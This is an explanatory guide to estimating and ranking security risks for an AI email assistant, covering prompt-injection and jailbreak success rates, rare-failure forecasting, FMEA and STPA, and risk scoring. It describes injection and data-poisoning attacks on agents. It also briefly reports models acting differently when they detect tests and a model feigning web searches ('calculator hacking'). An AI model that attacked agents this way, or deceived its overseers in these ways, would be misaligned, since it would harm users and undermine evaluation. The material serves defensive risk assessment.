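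Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, on the principle that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works. Their figures show that the defences can be broken, but not how often a claimant with $200 and a month of evenings would break them.

A measured attack success rate can depend as much on the strength of the attacker as on the system. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A company that tested only with people would therefore have thought GPT-5.1 was far safer than one that tested with GPT-Red would have.

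Determined attackers also combine weaknesses that look harmless separately. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two flaws in an OpenAI agent that the company's engineers had considered useless to an attacker. By combining them with a known way of hijacking agents, government-backed researchers could take over another user's agent half the time. A fixed test that tried each flaw separately would have recorded two failed attacks.

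Adaptive tests can overstate an attacker's chances. Anthropic describes its own as deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many tries, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the system and risks discovery with each attempt. The insurer should therefore match the tester to the attacker profile. To imitate the claimant, a colleague with no technical training could spend a few evenings sending emails and reading finished reports. To imitate the data-theft gang, the insurer should hire professionals, tell them how the assistant works and let them change their methods after each failure.

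### Why rates from different tests rarely compare

In their system cards, Anthropic reports that attackers got past GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 tries 20.0% of the time, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. Both used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, but OpenAI's set had 1,810 attacks and included a later round. Anthropic tested its competitors' models in their publicly available form, which may have had additional safeguards. Since the choice of attacks and test conditions can change one model's result by seven points, Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not a sound basis for ranking the two models.

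Two accurate figures in the same document can give very different impressions. OpenAI's card also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test. That figure is a share of single attacks by OpenAI's own automated attacker, while the 8.5% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 tries succeeded.

Comparing attacks that had different numbers of tries has also misled researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The study counted the new method as successful on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, but the older method had only one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries in 98% of cases.

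They then tried plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, on an old Llama 2 model. When they asked each one 50 times, at a setting that made the answers more random, the model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. In another study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, and many others had scored below 60%. The graders weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came from asking repeatedly.

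The success rate also depends on whether attempts, submissions or people are counted. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for grading, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of 217 active players in a ten-day contest solved the first task and about 34% solved the last. Neither percentage measures how many attempts the players needed.

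Tests also differ in what the attacker has to achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from one study and found that many were harmless, including one for advice on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answered the other nine would have looked unsafe, even though answering them was reasonable.

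Defences outside the model can affect the attack success rate more than the choice of model does. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, professional red-teamers' attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards. With one filter on incoming text and another on the agent's actions, the rate was 0.08%, or a single successful attack. The 31.5% figure is the relevant one for a deployer that rents the model without those filters.

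Common test standards would remove some of these differences. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for rigorous red teaming second for cost-effectiveness among all areas of AI security.

### Checking a reported rate

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer an email filter and claims that it cuts attack success to 0.5%. The team can ask the following:

- **What did the supplier count?** The figure could be a share of attempts, submissions, scenarios or people.
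- **How many tries did the attacker get?** If 0.5% is the rate per try, 20 independent tries would succeed about 10% of the time. A rate for 20 tries together would be much better news.
- **What counted as success?** Making a model print a silly phrase is easier than getting a customer's address into a draft.
- **Could the attackers adapt to the filter?** If they used a fixed set, the team should ask how old it is and whether the supplier trained the filter on it.
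- **Who graded the results, and how often was the grader wrong?** At 0.5%, a grader that wrongly flags or clears a few cases in a thousand can change the answer completely.
- **Which version did the supplier test, and what other defences were running?** The low rate may belong to a model or a second filter that the insurer doesn't use.
- **Were the successes spread out?** Ten successes in one scenario call for a different response from one success in each of ten.

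If the supplier can't answer, the insurer can resend its 400 emails with the filter switched on, using the same scenarios and grader. A fall from about 9 real leaks to none would be strong evidence that the filter stops those emails, but a fall to 6 could easily be chance. Either way, the team should then let its testers study the filter and try to get round it.

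## Estimating failures that testing has not shown

Suppose the insurer sends 300 test emails through the assistant with a new filter on, and no draft leaks anything. The true leak rate could still be well above zero. If each email independently has a chance *p* of causing a leak, the probability that *n* emails cause no leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no leaks is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 emails, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

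For 300 clean tests, the upper limit on the leak rate is 1%. The insurer's 40,000 monthly emails and their attachments come to about 100,000 documents (an illustrative figure), so the test results are compatible with up to 1,000 leaks a month. The team would need 300,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one leak a month.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or who had not yet had a disaster with an operation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts on average has a 73% chance of giving none on a set of 313. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set the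 paper compared had 2,100.

The 1% limit also depends on how the team ran the test. If the 300 emails were 15 copies of each of 20 scenarios, and a scenario either leaks readily or never does, the team has tested only 20 things. The exact formula then allows up to 14% of such scenarios to be vulnerable. The number of leaks found also depends on how hard anyone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to check this whenever a trial finds no harm. The insurer's search program catches 90% of real leaks, which raises the limit to 1.1%. If it caught only half, the limit would be 2%.

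Developers' reports of zero failures can be hard to interpret for the same reasons. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several near-zero results that developers have published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, so the same formula can't be applied to both. A "0%" published without the number of trials may be a rounded figure, and it can't support an upper limit on the failure rate.

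### Forecasting the worst inputs

The insurer can't run 300,000 tests, and a developer whose model answers billions of queries would need far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring how close it comes to causing a failure.

A model's output is partly random, so an email that produced a harmless draft today might produce a leak on its thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. These probabilities are often small but rarely zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers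 to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it.
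4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 3 approximately straight.

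In an illustrative case, the insurer measures 1,000 emails, and the line passes through a leak probability of 0.0001 for the top 1% of emails and 0.001 for the top 0.1%. Between these points, the natural logarithm of *p* shrinks from −9.2 to −6.9, which is three-quarters of its earlier size. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in the number of emails shrinks it by the same factor, to −5.2 at 10,000 emails and −3.9 at 100,000, or leak probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.02. The worst of a month's 100,000 emails would therefore leak about once in 50 tries, although no test email leaked more than about once in 1,000.

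Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk when no single document is likely to cause a leak. If each of the 100,000 documents had a leak probability of 0.00002, the chance of at least one leak in the month would be 86%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this total risk and the risk from the worst query.

They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

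The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more. In most of the tests, the forecast was of the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. A smaller, more realistic test counted any answer containing a key term. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half its tries.

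### Where the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not test attackers who adapt or users who change their habits. Even when both sets come from one source, a small sample can miss a rare kind of query that behaves differently from the rest. If one PDF in 5,000 is a scanned form with handwriting in the margins, the insurer's 1,000 emails will probably include none. The line will then describe only typed documents, even if it fits them well.

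Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this kind of forecast can fail on natural data. They took real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

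As a remedy, they propose training the model until its worst cases fall on the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They tried it only on models of up to 8 billion weights. A model can also learn to score well on the measure without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

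The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, in ways not meant to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a rephrasing raised the chance of a harmful answer from the small model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A probability measured for one email may therefore be of little use to the insurer when a customer makes the same point in other words, so the test set needs many wordings of each request.

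Measuring the probabilities also takes a lot of computation. To measure a leak probability of 0.0001 directly, the insurer would have to generate tens of thousands of drafts from a single email. Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and multiply each harmful one by the ratio between its probability under the original model and its probability under the altered copy. The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. But it requires the model's weights, which the insurer doesn't have. A deployer of a hosted model can usually do little more than ask the developer whether it makes such forecasts and how they turned out.

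### Replaying past traffic

Deployers can more easily copy OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It takes real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

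Using ordinary traffic also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional tests would underestimate how often it fails in real use.

Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of a misbehaviour rose by at least half or fell by at least a third, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate mainly for behaviours whose rates had changed, which a developer can't identify in advance.

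In one forecast for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error to about 2.5-fold.

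The insurer could replay 5,000 of last month's emails through each new model version, with the lookup tool connected to a copy of the records. It would need only its own mail and a grader, not the model's weights. But the published results are weak evidence for PDFs, because the researchers excluded conversations with file attachments from the forecasting tests. Simulating tools is also hard. In a separate experiment with coding agents, a second model invented the tools' responses, and a judge could usually tell the simulated run from the real one. When the second model had the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge did no better than chance.

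Replaying traffic misses failures that none of the replayed conversations trigger. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that requires some idea of which conversations are risky.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

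All these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already thought to look for. The Good–Turing method estimates how much remains outside the list of such behaviours. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose the insurer's handlers check a random sample of 4,000 drafts and find 12 bad ones. Three have a misplaced decimal point, two confuse the customer with the garage, and two cite an expired policy. Each of the other five has a fault found in no other draft. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. Here the estimate is 5/12, or about 42%.

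Removing each of the 12 failures in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 11 shows why this works. Five of the 12 have no match, so each of those five would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 11.

The estimate applies to the next failure, not the next draft. Since 12 of 4,000 drafts were bad, about 5 in 4,000 drafts should fail in a way that the sample didn't contain, or about 50 in a month of 40,000 drafts. The estimate doesn't measure how serious those failures would be. It is also very rough because it is based on only 12 failures, and a standard approximation puts the margin of error at more than 40 percentage points in each direction. The result also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. If the team counted every wrong number as one kind, fewer kinds would appear only once, and the estimate would be lower.

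The method assumes that the observed failures and the next one are independent draws from the same source. A random sample of ordinary drafts comes close to that, but red teaming doesn't. A tester may reuse a successful trick another 30 times, which makes the list look nearly complete, or move on after each success, which makes almost every kind of failure appear once. If the insurer paid a reward only for the first report of each flaw, every entry would be unique and the estimate would be 100%, whatever the system was like. The insurer should therefore keep its red-team findings out of this calculation.

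Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of the same idea. They reasoned that in a sample of about 700,000 replies, any new kind of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 should appear at least ten times. Their audit of GPT-5.4 found no new kind. This supports an upper limit of about one in 35,000 only if the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times. The only success they cite is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in an earlier model.

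### Failure mode and effects analysis

When failures are too rare to count, or the system isn't running yet, safety engineers reason through the design. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military adopted in the late 1940s, they take one component or step at a time and ask how it could fail, what would follow, what could cause the failure and what would reveal it.

For the report assistant, one row might be:

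| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF converter extracts text from a repair bill | It silently skips a page | The draft leaves out the labour charge, and the customer gets too little | The page is a scanned image with no text in it | A handler may open the PDF, but nothing prompts her to | The converter counts pages without text, and the draft carries a warning |

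This problem involved no attacker, and STRIDE would not have suggested it. The change is realistic because, in the small company's system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied, the PDF step already sends a processing status with its results and could send a warning about missing text the same way.

Analysts usually score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For a new system the frequency score is a guess, but test data can improve it. The insurer could count how many of 1,000 random PDFs from its archive have a page without text.

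FMEA is weakest at finding failures caused by interactions between components that each work as designed. It also tends to treat the people around the system as checks that either work or don't.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A team using it first writes down the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people and managers, and what feedback they get. For each control action, the team looks for four ways the controller could make the system unsafe: failing to act, acting when it shouldn't, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping too soon or going on too long. Finally, the team works out how each of these could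 happen.

In the report assistant, the handler is a controller, and sending the report is her control action:

| Control action | When it is unsafe | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler sends the report | She sends it before comparing the sum with the bill | The drafts have been right for weeks, the bill is in another window, and her manager counts emails answered | The screen shows the bill's total beside the draft's, and she types in any sum above $5,000 herself |

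The handler in this row is busy rather than careless. Twenty handlers share 40,000 emails a month, so each deals with about 100 a working day, or one every five minutes. A team using FMEA would probably have recorded "handler fails to check" and recommended more training. STPA leads the team to examine the workload, the screen layout and the manager's target. However, STPA takes longer, and the result depends on whether the team draws the control structure honestly.

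In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to image generators at several stages, from data preparation to use, and found hazards in the interactions between models, users and development teams. In a related study, *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, they interviewed 30 practitioners, who thought the methods could usefully structure risk assessment but would be hard to fit into the pace of the industry. These case studies and opinions don't establish that teams using either method have fewer failures later.

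A list of known failures can supply rows that a team wouldn't think of. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failures in agentic systems, which plan and act through tools. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures specific to agents from older ones that agents make worse. The entries include attacks, such as planting false memories in an agent, and failures that need no attacker, such as misinterpreting an instruction or losing track of where data came from. Another entry is the loss of knowledge in an organisation that has handed too much work to agents. This would happen to the insurer if its handlers forgot how to assess a claim on their own, and no test of the assistant would reveal it. The taxonomy gives no frequencies, so the team can use it to add rows but not to judge how likely each failure is.

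### When to count and when to reason

Estimates should rely mainly on counting when the failure is common enough to observe, a grader can recognise it, and future inputs will resemble past ones. Misread bills meet all three conditions. They should rely mainly on reasoning when a single failure would be intolerable, the system or tool is new, or an attacker chooses the inputs. The departing engineer calls for reasoning because she will act at most once and no sample of ordinary emails will include her case.

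In practice the team will alternate between analysing possible failures and measuring them. It used FMEA to identify skipped pages as a possible failure, and the insurer can now count them. If a random sample of drafts contained several errors from the end of the month, STPA would be a good way to examine how the handlers' targets might have contributed.

Every estimate in this section holds only for the conditions in which the team collected the data:

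- **Users.** If the insurer buys a competitor whose customers write in Spanish, tests on English emails no longer cover much of its mail.
- **Tools.** If the assistant gains the power to issue payments, its old error rate may stay the same while each error costs far more. It can also fail in ways that no earlier draft could have shown.
- **Inputs.** If a new app encourages customers to photograph their bills, the PDF converter will receive documents unlike any in the test.

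Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. Misbehaviour rates also drifted while a single model was in service. The typical drift was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of the drift.

A change in inputs that looks small can make a forecast of rare events badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures but differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the deployment is large enough. If 99.9% of the insurer's emails stay the same, its estimate of everyday errors will barely change. The other 0.1% is 40 emails a month, and the worst leak could come from one of them.

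## Ranking threats and choosing what to fix first

The insurer's team now has a list of several dozen threats and has measured success rates for a few of them. It can't deal with every threat this year, so it has to decide on an order. Many organisations do this by scoring every threat and starting with the highest score.

### Grids and scores

The most familiar way to score threats is with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis must cover every outcome possible for the system and typically has three to eight bands. The team picks a band on each axis, and the cell where they meet gives the threat's priority.

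The 2026 STRIDE-AI framework includes a grid of this kind. Analysts rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call a score of 20 or more critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium and 5 or less low. Their likelihood rating reflects how hard an attack is, from 1 for attacks that need a lot of resources and have no public tools to 5 for attacks that a beginner can carry out with automated tools.

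The rating leaves out how often anyone will try the attack. A threat with a likelihood of 1 can't score more than 5, so even a catastrophe would count as low. Poisoning the insurer's training data would be hard for an outsider but easy for the departing engineer, so the score depends on which adversary the analyst has in mind. In the framework's case study, fixes cut the attack success rate more than fivefold, but the score only halved, from 20 to 10. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores rely heavily on judgement and that analysts may disagree.

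DREAD replaces the two ratings with five, which the analyst scores from 1 to 10 and adds up: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. For the insurer, a planted instruction in a PDF might get 6, 3, 9, 2 and 8, and poisoned training data 9, 8, 3, 6 and 2. Both total 28, so the total doesn't distinguish a frequent nuisance from a rare disaster. DREAD also has no rating for how often attackers will try.

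The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, what privileges they need and how badly they could damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of others connected to it. Security teams use it to decide which patches to install first. CVSS doesn't account for the money at stake, and it has no field for recording that an attack works once in 45 tries, as the insurer's test emails did.

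*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS, DREAD and two other schemes to 56 attacks on language models. The scores hardly varied between types of attack, so they would be little help in ranking the attacks. Three language models produced the ratings and people checked them, so some of the similarity may have come from the raters rather than the schemes.

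### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP is developing a scheme called AIVSS that adjusts CVSS for AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March. The assessor rates ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and its ability to modify itself. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

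The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the insurer's prompt-injection flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0. The report assistant can't send anything without a handler and its lookup tool is read-only, so its ten ratings might add up to 3. With a multiplier of 0.97, the score is 7.9, or 5.3 with strong defences.

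The scheme does give useful advice on remedies. When most of the score comes from the agent's properties, OWASP recommends restricting its tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the underlying flaw won't help much.

However, the scheme separates serious threats poorly. The first four worked examples have CVSS scores between 7.1 and 9.4, but their AIVSS scores all fall between 9.4 and 10.0. This happens because, at the formula's default settings, any CVSS score above about 5.5 becomes critical for an agent whose ratings add up to 8. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, so a company with four such threats still could not use the scores to decide which to fix first.

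AIVSS also gives defences too little weight. The filters on Anthropic's browser agent reduced attack success almost 400-fold, but no defence can lower a score by more than a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. It also warns against averaging the scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

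### Cox's argument against grids

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that the trouble with grids lies in their mathematics and not only in careless use. Suppose the insurer uses this illustrative grid and multiplies the points:

| Points | Times a year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | Over 1 | Over $100,000 |

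A threat that occurs 0.9 times a year and costs $90,000 each time gets 2 × 2 = 4 points. One that occurs 0.11 times a year and costs $110,000 each time gets 2 × 3 = 6. The team would deal with the 6-point threat first, but it costs about $12,000 a year on average, compared with $81,000 for the other. Threats in the same cell can differ even more, since the middle cell covers average costs from $1,000 to $100,000 a year.

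Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that a grid can do worse than choosing at random when frequent threats tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his proof, calls the possibility of ranking errors "seriously counter-intuitive".

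A risk grid with two bands on each axis, divided at a 50% annual chance and a loss of $500,000, can rank threats in the wrong order. A threat with a 40% chance of costing $350,000 is in the lower band on both axes, so it gets the lowest priority. A threat with a 10% chance of costing $650,000 ranks higher because its loss is in the upper band. Yet the first threat has an expected annual loss of $140,000, compared with $65,000 for the second. If the chance (as a decimal) and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75 for every threat, as they do for these two, the grid reverses every pair to which it gives different priorities, whereas ranking at random would get half of those pairs right on average.

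Security threats often follow this pattern, since minor incidents are far more common than disasters. Badly designed grids add to the problem. An article in the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their grids inconsistently, so that some red cells represented smaller risks than some yellow ones.

Defenders of grids reply that they are quick to use and get people talking. Julian Talbot (2018), who repeats Cox's objections in full, still finds grids very effective for getting timely results from a workshop with a good facilitator. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical of grids, notes that people praise them most when they have little or no data. An insurer with 40 threats could sort them in an afternoon. If a handler and an engineer choose different cells for a threat, they will probably discover that they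 have different attacks in mind.

Teams can have a valuable discussion about threats without a grid. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the time people spend debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent working out how an accident could happen and which controls are critical. Asking "How many times a year?" takes no longer than asking for a likelihood band, and somebody can check the answer later. A sensible compromise is to use a grid to set aside clearly minor threats and to estimate the rest in dollars.

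### Ranking by expected loss

The expected annual loss from a threat is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average cost of a successful attempt. The insurer's team calculates this for three threats. All figures are illustrative.

| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Cost of a success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected attachments | 10 campaigns | 0.37 | $50,000 | $185,000 |
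| Stolen service credentials | 0.2 thefts | Already counted | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 0.05 | 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $50,000 |

A campaign is one attacker sending 20 emails. Based on the red-team test, 0.37 is the chance that at least one of those emails produces a draft containing another customer's details. Service credentials are the passwords the assistant uses for the mailbox and the record database.

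The ranking is only as reliable as its inputs, so the team should vary each one and see whether the order changes. Based on the test, a campaign's chance of success could be anywhere from 15% to 62%, which gives an expected loss of $75,000 to $310,000. Injected attachments rank first across that range. But credentials and poisoning swap places if poisoning attempts occur more than 0.06 times a year instead of 0.05. Nobody at the insurer can tell whether attempts occur once in 17 years or once in 20, so the team should treat these two threats as tied.

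The definition of success matters more than either of these changes. The $50,000 is an average over all campaigns that get a leak into a draft, including those where a handler catches it and the insurer pays only for an investigation. If somebody used $50,000 as the cost of a leak that reaches the attacker, they would have to pair it with the chance of that happening, which is about 4%. The expected loss would fall to $20,000, and injected attachments would drop from first place to last. The team should write down which event each probability and cost refers to, so that nobody combines figures for different events.

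### Ranking the remedies

The largest threat isn't necessarily the best one to fix first. The insurer has two proposals for the coming year. It could spend $5,000 to change the service passwords automatically every day, which would halve the loss from stolen credentials. It could also spend $100,000 on a filter that would remove 80% of the loss from injected attachments.

| Remedy | Cost | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar | Saving minus cost |
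|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily password changes | $5,000 | $30,000 | $6.00 | $25,000 |
| Attachment filter | $100,000 | $148,000 | About $1.50 | $48,000 |

With $50,000 to spend, the insurer can afford only the password changes. With $105,000 or more, it should do both, since each saves more than it costs. If it could afford either but choose only one, the filter would be better, because it leaves the company $48,000 ahead, compared with $25,000 for the password changes. Saving per dollar is therefore the right measure when money is short, but it can mislead when the choice is between a small remedy and a large one.

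The filter is also the riskier purchase, because it pays for itself within the year only if injected attachments would otherwise cost at least $125,000. That requires a campaign success rate of at least 25%, but the test results are also consistent with a rate of 15%. The password changes would break even at an expected loss from stolen credentials of $10,000, a sixth of the estimate.

Remedies for the same threat overlap, so the team can't just add up their savings. Suppose restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own record cost $10,000 and removed 70% of the injection loss. The remaining loss would be $55,500, and the $100,000 filter could save at most $44,400 of it. The team should recalculate the savings after each decision. If a remedy lasts several years, the team should count its savings over all of them.

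Expert rankings also show that the most important problems aren't always the best investments. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts about AI security, only two areas appeared in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first for importance but wasn't among the ten most cost-effective areas, while a shared library of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important.

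### Combining tests, records and judgement

For the loss table, tests can measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how often anyone will attempt it. If a test found no successes, the team should enter the upper limit from the rule of three as a cautious figure, not zero. Records can help estimate the number of attempts if the team knows how many organisations or years they cover. The team has to estimate the rest by judgement, which usually includes the cost of something that has never happened.

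OWASP combined expert judgement with incident records to rank the threats in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), hundreds of experts contributed. Cyber Security News reports that the project also collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The project gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents of it have been recorded.

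Giving the votes more weight makes sense if many victims never notice or report a prompt injection, but it also helps a mistaken consensus outweigh contrary evidence. A fixed split also gives incident data the same weight whether victims nearly always report a weakness or hardly ever detect it.

Updating a prior estimate avoids the fixed split because new evidence gets more weight as it accumulates. The insurer's 0.5 probability that poisoning would succeed was a guess. Suppose the team counts that guess as four trials, two of which succeeded. It then fine-tunes ten separate test models on different sets of planted emails, and two learn what the attacker wanted. The new estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (4 + 10), or about 0.29, which lowers the expected loss from $50,000 to about $29,000. Statisticians call this updating a beta distribution.

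The answer depends on how much the team trusts its first guess. If it had counted the guess as 40 trials, 20 of them successful, the same results would have given 22 ÷ 50 = 0.44. The team should decide how much weight to give the guess before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever weight preserves its original opinion.

The team starts its estimate of poisoning attempts from the company's own history, because no test can supply the number. The head of claims remembers three employees who falsified files in ten years, or 0.3 a year. She guesses that one in six such people would have the access and the nerve to tamper with training data, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. If she had said one in five, the estimate would have been 0.06 and poisoning would have ranked equal with stolen credentials. Writing the estimate as 0.3 × 1/6 shows colleagues which part comes from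 a count and which part is a guess they should argue about.

### SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyber attacks

The research organisation SaferAI has tried this kind of estimate on a much larger scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI increases the yearly damage from nine types of cyber attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. The estimates cover attackers who use AI against other targets, so they don't belong in the insurer's table, but the method would also work for attacks on AI systems.

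The work took six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with an attacker from RAND's five classes, a type of target and a method. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each necessary stage, taken from ATT&CK.
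3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability. The researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI model could complete tasks up to a given difficulty.
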